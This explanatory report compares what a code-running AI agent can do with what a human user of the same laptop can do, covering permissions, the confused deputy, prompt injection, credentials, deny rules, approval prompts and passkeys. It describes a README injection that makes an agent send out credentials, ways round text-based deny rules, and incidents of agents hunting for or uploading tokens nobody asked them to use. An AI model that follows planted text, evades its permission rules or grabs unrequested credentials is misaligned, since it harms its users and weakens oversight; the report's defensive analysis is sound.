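# What an AI Agent That Can Run Code Can Do, Compared with a Human User of the Same Computer

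## How a computer treats a person and a program

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. The model only reads and produces text. The software, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools such as a web search, a calendar lookup or, in the agents discussed here, a way to run programs on a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a definition from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." AutoGPT was among the first such systems to attract wide attention. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed, working in a developer's own files and command line. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, also has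 access to its user's email, calendar and online accounts.

Many of these agents have arbitrary code execution, which means they can run any program they write instead of being limited to a fixed list of actions. People often conclude that such an agent can do whatever a person at the same computer can do. That is partly true because of how operating systems set permissions.

### From the model's output to the kernel

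*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, works. Suppose a developer asks the agent to add a diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, the current folder and the developer's request, and sends it to the model, which usually runs on a remote server. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request, a short piece of structured text that names the tool `shell` and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. So far the model has only produced text, as it does for any other request, and the command has not yet run on the developer's machine.

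The scaffold reads the request and starts a process, which is a running program, on the machine. Each process is labeled with the user account it runs under, which the operating system uses to decide what the program may do. Often the first process is a shell, a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. The shell starts `cat`, which must request the file from the kernel because an ordinary program cannot fetch it from the disk itself. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks and carries out every request for files, devices and network connections. It compares the account on the process with the file's owner and the rules on who may read or change the file. If the rules allow the read, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, and `cat` prints the contents. Otherwise the kernel returns an error. In both cases the scaffold collects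 the output, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds before the model produces a closing message.

The developer can do the same thing by hand by opening a terminal window, typing `cat README.md` and pressing Enter. She and the terminal replace the model and the scaffold, but everything from the shell onward is the same, including the kernel's check. If she double-clicked the file's icon instead, a file manager and a text editor would replace the shell and `cat`, and the kernel would still compare her account with the file's rules. The check uses only the account number and the rules, because the kernel has no record of whether a human or a model chose the command.

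Security researchers criticized this design long before language models could run code. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) points out that widely used operating systems grant file permissions by user account, so every program a user starts gets all of the user's access. It compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, receives two names as plain strings and must look them up itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. The second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, receives two files that the shell has already opened, and needs no other access. Both run with all of the account's access. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), makes the same criticism using Solitaire as an example. The game needs only a window, some processor time and a file for the score, but on an ordinary desktop system it can delete any file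 its player can delete and search the player's email.

Both works predate some of the protections on current computers. For example, macOS now asks the user before an application can read certain folders. Such rules distinguish one application from another, but they still do not distinguish a person's choices from a model's within the same application.

Solitaire has more access than it needs, but this does no harm until someone exploits a bug in the game. An agent uses the extra access, and whoever starts it cannot list in advance which programs it will run. Bolin's sample list of tools includes a weather tool that only accepts a latitude and a longitude and returns alerts. The shell tool on the same list allows far more, because it accepts any command. If no existing program does the job, the model can write one and run it.

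### The claim of equivalence

Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, an article from around the start of 2026, states the claim most boldly. It argues that because people instruct computers in code, an agent that can code can "do almost anything you do on a computer", and that the only question about a task is whether it happens digitally. The writer, who had no coding experience, had spent two weeks giving Claude Code digital tasks. It drafted a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, which the writer says had no errors, and chose a date for theatre tickets by checking a calendar against the theatre's website.

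Others who are just as impressed claim less. Willison, posting as simonw on Hacker News, wrote that coding agents can effectively do anything a human could do "by typing commands into a computer", which excludes what people do with a mouse, a phone or their own face. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, from September 2025, presents giving agents a computer, "allowing them to work like humans do", as a design principle. The principle describes how agents work and doesn't guarantee any particular result. In the talk *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, Matin (2025), an engineer who works on agent security at OpenAI, predicts that every agent will come to execute code, but does not claim that such an agent equals a human user. The prediction rests on code often being the efficient way to do tasks unrelated to programming. For example, when someone gives OpenAI's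 o3 model a picture with a question about it, the model may run a program to crop the image or extract its text, even though nobody asked for a program.

Without the "almost", Transformer's claim is easy to test. Let H be everything a particular person can bring about at a particular computer, and A everything an agent can bring about by running code there. The claim is then H ⊆ A, and a single item in H that is missing from A refutes it. With the "almost", the question is how much of H lies outside A and how much that remainder matters, which is messier but probably more useful to ask.

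The kernel's check shows only that the same request, from the same program under the same account, gets the same answer whether a person or a model is behind it. Some of what a person does at a computer, such as reading a code off a phone or remembering a password, involves no such request. Being allowed to make a request also doesn't help an agent if the model never comes up with it. The agent in the Transformer article had a browser extension as well as a command line, so its successes didn't come from code execution alone, and the article compares the result to a smart person on the first day of a job. Two weeks of one enthusiast's tasks are good evidence that an agent can do a wide range of tasks, but they can't show how often it would fail.

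### Permission and authority

A program can cause effects that the kernel would not let it cause directly, if another program has the permission and acts on its requests. Miller therefore distinguishes permission, which covers the actions a program may perform directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, whether directly or through other programs. In his example, two programs called Alice and Bob run on a system with the file `/etc/passwd`, where Unix keeps its list of accounts. Alice may write to the file and Bob may not, but Bob may send Alice messages, and Alice writes whatever text they contain to the file. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file even though it lacks permission.

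Alan Karp, another specialist in this kind of access control, gives a more everyday example in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread that Nicol started in August 2026. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but every visitor to the site sees the contents because the server reads the file and sends them out. Someone who looked only at the permissions might wrongly think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, since authority depends on how the programs it communicates with behave.

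That dependence makes authority hard to calculate. Miller calls what Bob will in the end be able to cause his eventual authority, EA, and regards computing it exactly as intractable. One can compute an outer limit, TA, from the layout of permissions alone, by supposing that any program might pass on anything it is able to pass on. A tighter limit, BA, also takes account of how some of those programs are known to behave. The three nest:

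EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If an effect lies outside TA, Bob cannot cause it by any route the system's rules allow. If it lies inside, he may be able to cause it, and a more definite answer requires trusting one's knowledge of the programs in between. (*Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues (2016), later proposed formal definitions for these notions.) A list of the files an account may open does not set such a limit, and it tends to understate what an agent running under that account can cause.

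The analysis assumes that programs work as specified, and Miller sets covert channels aside. An agent that can find a bug in the kernel may be able to do things the rules forbid.

### What an agent may do and what it will manage to do

In the same thread, Karp warns that the difference between permission and authority is not the difference between what one may do and what one can do. The warning matters for agents because authority describes what would happen if a program made certain requests, whether or not a given model would think of those requests and get them right.

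Matin says that with o3 and o4-mini the question moved from whether a model can perform an action to whether it should have permission to. This is a fair description for someone who builds the controls, but whether the model can perform the action still matters. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview that let Claude Code operate a Mac through its screen. According to *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026), the company warned that this takes much longer and produces more errors than doing the same task through Connectors, its ready-made links to other services. So even when the user consents to both routes, the agent succeeds more often through Connectors. The advantage of using the screen, according to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, is that an agent that receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes can work in applications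 that nobody built for automation.

An agent's effective capability is what it can get done in a given setting, at a stated reliability. For a task to fall within it, there has to be some sequence of actions that completes the task and meets four conditions:

1. The machine, and every other system involved, permits each action in the sequence.
2. The agent's interface can issue each action. A click on a picture of a button is out of reach for an agent that can only send text commands, unless it can find or write a program that makes the click.
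3. The model finds the sequence, including whatever repairs it needs when a step goes wrong.
4. The model attempts it, and neither declines nor stops halfway.

Permission here includes permission to make requests of other programs, so it also covers the indirect effects that Miller calls authority. The first two conditions depend on the machine and the scaffold, and inspecting those is often enough to settle them. The last two depend on the model and vary from run to run, so the definition needs a stated reliability. Without one, "it can do this" might mean that the agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten or in one out of fifty. All four conditions also apply to a person, but a person's strengths are different. The developer has hands and a phone but may not know which command she needs.

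*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three kinds of capability for auditors of AI systems. The distinctions depend on a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could show given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are those it could show right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus those it could gain by first using its current affordances to obtain more. A trained model in cold storage, for example, has the absolute capability to be a chatbot but has no contextual capabilities. GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but the sum is a reachable capability if it has a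 web browser, because it can navigate to a calculator.

Arbitrary code execution makes most of its difference to the reachable kind. An agent with a fixed list of tools is limited to those tools and whatever they lead to. An agent that can run any code can often make or install a tool it lacks, so its initial tools are a poor guide to what it might do later. Sharkey and colleagues also separate capability from propensity, the tendency to show one behaviour over another. They cite GPT-3.5, which usually refused requests for harmful content, though users who got round the refusals showed that it could produce such content. Propensity corresponds to the fourth condition above, and affordances correspond roughly to the first two. The match is loose because the Apollo definitions concern potential behaviours and don't specify a success rate.

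### An example laptop

Suppose a developer runs an agent in a terminal window on her laptop, under her everyday account. At first the agent has no sandbox, meaning that nothing outside its own processes enforces extra limits on them.

Her home folder contains a project folder with the source code she has asked the agent to work on. Outside the project folder, it contains an SSH key, a small file that proves her identity to her company's servers and code-hosting service when she logs in or uploads changes. Her browser is open and already logged in to her email and several work sites, so they load without a password. This setup is ordinary. Pirch and colleagues observe that OpenClaw-style agents need access to credentials and local files to act for their users.

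The laptop also has a password-protected administrator account, which can install software for every user, alter protected settings and read other people's files. The developer knows the password and has not written it down anywhere on the machine. Her phone is on the desk beside the laptop, with no cable or software link between the two. Some of the services she uses treat the phone as a second factor. In addition to a password, they require a code from the phone or a tap on its screen before she can log in or make a sensitive change. The human user in this comparison is the developer herself, sitting at the laptop.

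## What an agent inherits from the user's account, and how permissions narrow it

When the developer starts an agent on the example laptop, it runs under her everyday account, so it can read and change the project she wants help with, as well as her tax records, her other programs' settings files and every other project in her home folder. It cannot read another person's private files or install software for the whole machine, because it lacks the administrator password.

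Besides files, the account can give an agent access to API keys, logged-in browser sessions and internal networks. Developers often keep API keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services, in environment variables. These are named values that a shell copies into each program it starts, and the command `env` prints them all. Browser sessions depend on cookies, small pieces of data that a site issues at login and the browser stores in the home folder and sends back with each later request. Some browsers encrypt cookies with a key protected by the operating system, so a copy of the file may be useless, but a program that can start or control the browser may not need the file. If the laptop is on her company's network, any process on it can usually connect to internal services that trust machines on that network.

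In *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software developer Alpert (2025) writes that she would want to keep an agent away from her password manager, her bank, the file with her Amazon cloud keys and the API keys in her environment variables. She sees no good way to block only those. Desktop systems have some protections, such as asking before a program records the screen, but users have to switch most of them off to let an agent operate the computer.

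An agent's environment limits the worst that can happen, but the model's habits affect how often anything bad happens. The economist paulgp therefore goes a little too far in *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents* when he concludes that whether one can let an agent run without approvals depends entirely on what is within its reach and not on how far one trusts the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The log gives no rate, but it shows that agents sometimes look for credentials nobody had directed them to use.

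### Ambient authority

The agent gets all this at once because of how programs ask for files. In C, a program can request a file for reading with `open("notes.txt", O_RDONLY)`. The request names the file and the operation, but doesn't include any evidence that the program should have access. The kernel instead checks the permissions of the account attached to the process. Specialists in access control call this ambient authority, meaning that the permission comes from the program's surroundings rather than from the request. Knowing the path of the developer's SSH key doesn't give anyone the right to read it, but any program running under her account can get the contents by requesting that path.

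A program in this position cannot limit itself to the permissions that one job requires, or tell the kernel whom it is acting for. The alternative is to pass the program a file that is already open, as the shell does in `cat < foo.txt`. The file descriptor then both identifies the file and authorizes its use. The access-control literature calls such a reference a capability, but this report calls it a "handle" to avoid confusion with what a model is able to do.

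In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested how readily an agent uses whatever authority is available to it. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and run a pipeline of scripts. Goel ran four scenarios ten times each without defenses and ten times with them. When the environment variables held secrets, the agent went beyond its task in all ten undefended runs. When the task needed only the file tools, the agent still used the shell in 40% of runs. Ten runs with one model can't establish a general rate, and the unnecessary use of the shell may have done no harm. The result with secrets is harder to dismiss, but one can easily address the problem by removing the secrets from the environment before the agent starts.

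### How one stored key reaches other machines

The SSH key lets the agent act beyond the laptop. The company's server stores the public half of the key, and the private half is a file in the developer's home folder. At login, the laptop produces a digital signature that only the private half can make. The server checks it against the public half and opens a session under her account. The laptop's kernel doesn't control what happens on the server. It only lets a program read the private key file, but that is enough for the program to run commands on the server as her.

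The user may have encrypted the key file, which makes a copy useless without the passphrase. But many developers also run a helper program that holds the unlocked key in memory and signs on request for processes under the same account. An agent can then log in with a key that it cannot read, so in Miller's terms it has the authority without the permission.

Software companies commonly use automated pipelines to test new code and install it on live systems. Goel describes these pipelines as a way of amplifying privileges, because an agent with few rights of its own can trigger one that holds production credentials and has broad network connections. If the agent can upload a change to a script that the pipeline runs, it can do much of what the pipeline can, unless the company requires someone else to approve the change first.

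API keys are often worse than SSH keys in this respect. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, says that a static API key does not prove who is using it and typically gives access to a service's functions without finer limits. A bearer token is a string that may carry some limits, but a service accepts it from anyone who has it, including someone who copied it. People leave both unprotected in notes, logs and configuration files, and the agent in Anthropic's incident searched configuration files.

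### The confused deputy

Who directs the agent's use of its access is a separate problem from what it can access, and programmers faced it long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a story he called nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file called `(SYSX)STAT` in the directory where the compiler itself was stored. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`. One customer learned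 that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

No part of the system malfunctioned. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's instruction. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

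The obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in `SYSX`, but the compiler predated that name, and some customers might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse `(SYSX)BILL`, but `SYSX` held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list of refused names whenever a new one appeared. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

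Hardy's solution was to use handles. The company gives the compiler a handle to the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging output. A customer who has no handle to the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, so the compiler doesn't need to check file names.

A company-wide AI assistant can reproduce the Tymshare case almost exactly. In one of Goel's scenarios, the assistant runs under company credentials that give it access to a wide range of source code. An employee who has no access to a repository asks for its contents, and the assistant fetches them. An agent can therefore sometimes do more than its user could at the same computer.

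### Prompt injection

The agent on the developer's laptop has no more permissions than she has, but a stranger can use it to gain access he doesn't have. Suppose she asks it to analyze a project from the internet, and the README tells AI tools to run a certain command as part of the analysis. The agent reads the file and runs the command. In Goel's example, the command inherits the credentials in the environment and sends them to a server that the attacker controls. At each check, the kernel correctly allows the action because her account is permitted to take it.

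This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a file, web page or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the developer's request and the contents of the README as parts of one text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, lists defenses such as marking certain passages as data or training models to give instructions priority. These defenses all impose a distinction between data and instructions that the technology doesn't have built in, so the article proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Pirch and colleagues found the problem in the design of all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined, all of which put trusted and untrusted text into one context.

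The agent's problem closely resembles the compiler's but is harder to fix. The compiler received the customer's file name in a known place, so a designer could require a handle there instead, but any sentence in a model's input might change what the model does next. Handles would still limit the damage. An agent with a handle only to the project folder couldn't open the SSH key, whatever the README contained, although a planted sentence could still get it to insert a flaw into the project.

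People also follow planted instructions, as in phishing, and current agents vary widely in how often they do. In Goel's scenario with injected instructions, GPT-5.1 without defenses behaved unsafely in 90% of runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test from July 2026, in which the firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With a protective mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access.

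Anthropic paid for this comparison and comes out well in it. The testers had optimized their attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed to defeat it. The ten repeats of a scenario are also not independent trials. If one counts scenarios instead of attempts, zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% for new scenarios of the same kind (the usual 95% bound, 3 divided by 72). The test suggests that a recent model with a good filter is much harder to trick than Goel's agent, but it can't show that a determined attacker would fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's author, who advises against hoping for a fix and recommends reducing both the risk and the impact. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use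 for a language model.

### Least privilege when the task is open-ended

Reducing the impact mostly means applying the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Those permissions are easy to list for Solitaire, but hard to list in advance for an agent that may have to install a library, search old emails or start a database to finish its task.

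The US government is studying this question but has not yet answered it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST's cybersecurity center, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to that of the person who approved the action. Comments were open from February 5 to April 2, 2026. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the program entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for November. According to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has since released a summary of the comments and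 is still collecting feedback. It plans a demonstration with commercial products. For now, the project covers agents inside companies, not those from untrusted outside sources.

In the meantime developers narrow an agent's permissions with the means they already have.

### A separate account for the agent

If the agent has its own account, the kernel's ordinary permission check can distinguish its requests from the developer's. She can share the project folder with that account and close the rest of her home folder to it. The agent then can't read her SSH key or cookies, and it doesn't inherit her environment variables as long as it starts in a fresh session. Logs also record which of the two did what. NIST considers the lack of such a record a main fault of running agents under a local user's account, because a company can no longer show that the user herself took an action.

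This protection has existed for decades, but as Alpert observes, everyone does all their work under a single account. To make the separation easier, Microsoft announced in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) that agents would get a separate standard account, without administrator rights, and their own desktop on which to work beside the user. The feature was in preview in December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which turned it on for every user of the machine. The agent worked in a separate Windows session, which takes fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

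An agent under this scheme has limited access to the user's profile folder, but it can request access to six folders inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Early versions granted this access when the feature was on. Later versions require the user's consent, and she can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The agent can also use whatever is open to all users of the machine, including most shared applications.

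On the example laptop, the six folders would not include an SSH key kept in its usual folder, but they probably would include her tax records, because people keep those in Documents. The user consents to all six folders at once, so an agent that needs one spreadsheet may also get years of correspondence. Microsoft warns that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. A separate account reduces what a hijacked agent can leak but does not prevent the hijacking. The agent also normally keeps the laptop's access to the company network, because both accounts share one connection.

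### Short-lived credentials for one task

A separate account limits what the agent can do on the laptop, but many tasks require it to log in to other systems. The developer could copy her SSH key into the agent's account, but that would restore most of the access that the separation removed. It is better to give the agent its own credential, limited to one task and set to expire soon.

Services usually narrow an agent's permissions with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program a token with stated rights. If the developer wants the agent to upload a fix, her code-hosting service could issue a token that permits uploads to one repository for one hour. An attacker who takes over the agent with a planted instruction can't use that token to read other repositories or log in to the company's servers, and a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it because it has expired. NIST describes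 extensions that add further restrictions. Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permissions in much finer detail than the broad categories of ordinary tokens. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that the caller must prove it has, so a copied token does not work by itself.

None of this prevents misuse within the token's limits. A hijacked agent can still upload harmful code to the one repository during the hour, and if the upload starts a deployment pipeline, the consequences may extend well beyond what the token covers. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the hijacked agent is the rightful holder of the key. If the agent can still read the developer's broad SSH key, the narrow token mainly improves her logs and adds little protection. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited authorization may find forgotten credentials and use them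 to gain further privileges.

Narrow credentials are also less convenient. Goel notes that they require software to issue and manage them, and that tight limits can complicate a task that turns out to need more access than expected. Identity companies still favor them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarizes responses to a separate NIST request, reports that Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others call for agents to have unique credentials, limited authorization and revocation at machine speed. Some of them sell such systems, but the technical case doesn't depend on their endorsement. Individuals have fewer options than companies. If a person gives an agent her own password for a shop or a bank, the site may be unable to distinguish the agent from her, and NIST expects people to keep doing this until the secure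 way is also easy.

### Deny rules on command text

A scaffold can also refuse certain commands before it starts any process. Suppose the developer adds a rule against `cat ~/.ssh/*`, which would print her key. The rule only compares text, so it blocks that exact command but doesn't stop the agent from using `head` instead of `cat`, copying the folder and printing the copy, or writing a two-line Python script that opens the file. In each case, the kernel receives the same request to read the file, and it permits that request.

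She could add rules for those commands too, but she would end up where Tymshare did with its file names, because an agent that can write any program can write endless variations with the same effect. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would read the key. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from practice. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that inspects the agent's actions before they run, is instructed to judge an action by its real effect rather than by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to assess the script.

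Rules that permit commands go wrong in the same way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node with any input. The second kind of rule is nearly equivalent to the first, because Python can start any other program on the machine, though the person who writes it may think it is narrow. Anthropic's reviewing mode ignores the broad rules on its list, but the company concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

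Pirch and colleagues found a further weakness in all four of their agents, which enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. If the rules are in a settings file that the agent's account can write to, an agent with a shell can edit them. Anthropic's reviewer treats a change to the agent's own permission settings as grounds for blocking an action. Deny rules are still useful against mistakes, when the agent proposes a harmful command in its usual form and would accept a refusal. They are a poor defense against an agent that keeps looking for another way, whether to follow a planted instruction or to finish the task.

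### Approval prompts

The remaining method is to have the developer approve or refuse each command, which the scaffold displays before the agent runs it. In principle, she then judges every action again. In a qualitative comparison of defenses, Goel rates human approval high on security and low on autonomy, and warns about fatigue.

The standard objection to approval prompts is that people soon accept them out of habit. paulgp describes people pressing "y" without thinking, until the prompts slow them down and protect nothing. Alpert admits that she usually approves what the agent proposes. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated login confirmation requests to that person's phone until they accept one.

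Anthropic's figures seem to support this. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 put the share at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they evidently read some of what they are shown, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

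Researchers can tell whether users read permission prompts or approve them out of habit only if they know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

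The decline supports the objection, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the early prompts, so long repetition can't be the whole explanation. Some testers may not have recognized the danger, and others may not have cared much because they were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. A developer on her own laptop would probably do better, though how much better is unknown. The prompt may also show only `python build.py`, in which case even a careful developer can't tell what she is approving unless she opens the script.

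Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing most prompts with its automatic reviewer. It calls the reviewer auto mode and made it the default for several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The session comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

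The reviewer makes different mistakes from a tired person. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone past its instructions, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review changes to high-stakes systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Approval by a person or a model also doesn't change the account's permissions, so a dangerous command that is approved can reach everything the account can.

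## Actions that require a person

When a coding agent's own software asks the developer to approve a command, both the program that asks and the command run under her account. Other checks on the same laptop require a password or fingerprint, and programs under that account can't bypass them. Banks and shops also check who is making a request. Passing these checks is the most obvious thing the developer can do that her agent can't. Most of them block only one step of a task, though, and the agent can often do the rest once a person has completed that step.

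### The trusted path and administrator confirmation

A trusted path is a channel between a person and the operating system that other programs can't imitate. Without one, a program could fill the laptop's display with a perfect copy of the login screen and record the password the developer types. She couldn't detect the fake by looking at the screen, because a program can draw whatever the operating system can draw. The US Department of Defense included a trusted path in its criteria for secure computers in the 1980s. A familiar example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which Windows handles itself and doesn't pass to ordinary programs, so a fake login screen can't intercept it.

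Windows protects administrator confirmation in a similar way. When a program tries to install software for every user, Windows by default dims the screen and shows a confirmation request on a separate "secure desktop". Programs running under the developer's account can't draw on that desktop, capture it or send it clicks, so an agent that works from screenshots can't see the dialog or press its buttons. On the example laptop, the dialog also requires the administrator password, which the agent doesn't have. On many home computers, the everyday account is an administrator account, and the dialog needs only a click on "Yes". Microsoft has long declined to treat that weaker setup as a security boundary.

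The command line has less protection. On macOS and Linux, an account with the right to use `sudo` can run a command as administrator after entering a password. `sudo` can't detect whether a person or a program entered the password, so it stops an agent only if the agent doesn't have it. A user who pastes the password into the agent's chat removes that barrier. After accepting a password, `sudo` usually doesn't require it again for a few minutes, so a command the agent runs in the same terminal during that time may run as administrator without it.

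macOS shows a consent prompt when an application tries to read folders such as Documents, record the screen, or control other applications. Apple built these prompts to ignore simulated clicks, though security researchers have found ways past that protection. A bigger weakness is that macOS records each answer for the whole application, and it generally treats a command started in a terminal window as part of the terminal application. If a developer let her terminal read Documents last year, an agent she starts there today can read it too, without a prompt.

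### User presence and user verification

A website can't use the laptop's secure desktop, so it needs another way to check that a person is there. Many sites now use passkeys, which are key pairs like the one behind the developer's SSH login, but each made for a single site. The private key stays on an authenticator, which may be a phone, a USB key or a component of the laptop. Passkeys are based on WebAuthn, a standard from the web standards organization W3C. The latest version, *Web Authentication* (2026), describes a login as a "ceremony", meaning a network protocol in which people take part alongside computers.

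The person performs the authorization gesture, a physical interaction with the authenticator. In a test of user presence, someone typically touches the device. Anyone's touch counts, and the result is only yes or no. In user verification, the authenticator itself checks a fingerprint, PIN or password to distinguish one user from another, and reports only the result to the site. Two colleagues who know the same PIN count as the same user, and W3C notes that even verification doesn't tell a site who the person is.

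Verification is better than a touch for telling people apart, but a touch can be harder for a program to supply. People usually type a USB key's PIN on the laptop's keyboard, so a program that had learned the PIN might be able to enter it, but it couldn't touch the key.

This protection depends on the authenticator being a physical object that the agent can't operate. The standard also allows authenticators that are entirely software on an ordinary computer. A password manager that holds passkeys might require only an on-screen click, which an agent that controls the screen could make. A site can guard against this by requesting attestation, a signed statement about where the authenticator came from, and accepting only certain hardware. It can also require user verification. The default setting, "preferred", makes the browser try to obtain verification but lets the login succeed without it.

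### One login on the example laptop

Suppose the developer asks the agent to publish a new release of her project, but her code-hosting service requires her to log in again first, and her passkey is on her phone.

1. The agent opens the login page. The service's server sends a script and a challenge, which is a string of fresh random bytes.
2. The script asks the browser for proof of identity, and the browser looks for an authenticator. Because nothing links the phone to the laptop, the browser displays a QR code.
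3. The developer scans the code with her phone, which opens a temporary connection to the browser. The phone shows her which site is asking and which of her accounts she can use.
4. She puts her finger on the phone's sensor.
5. The phone signs a response that includes the challenge and the site's address, and sends it back. The private key stays on the phone.
6. The server checks the signature against the public key it has stored, and sets a login cookie in the browser.

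The agent can do the first two steps alone, but it has to wait at steps 3 and 4. No program on the laptop can produce the signature, and an old one can't be reused because the challenge changes each time. If the developer is away, the task stops. After step 6, however, the browser has an ordinary logged-in session, which the agent can use like the sessions that were already open. One touch may give the agent access for days, depending on how long the service's sessions last. Some services therefore require another gesture before a sensitive action, such as changing a password or sending money.

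One-time codes are weaker than passkeys as a second factor. A six-digit code from a phone app works for whoever types it in time, so the developer can read it out to the agent, and an attacker can use a fake website to trick her into entering it. A passkey's signature covers the site's address, so a signature obtained by a fake site won't work at the real one. This protection doesn't stop an agent in her own browser, because the agent is at the real site.

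The gesture also shows little about what the developer agreed to. W3C takes consent to include reading and understanding the prompt. In this login, the phone correctly shows her that the code-hosting service is requesting a login, but not what the agent will do afterwards or whether a planted instruction led to the request.

### Physical acts

Code on the laptop can affect the physical world only through devices connected to the laptop. The developer can plug in a backup drive, swap a network cable or pick up her phone, but the agent can't. Many such limits depend on the equipment. Companies often fit servers with a separate controller that lets an administrator switch them on remotely, and a cloud customer can restart a virtual machine with one command. An agent with the right credentials could do either.

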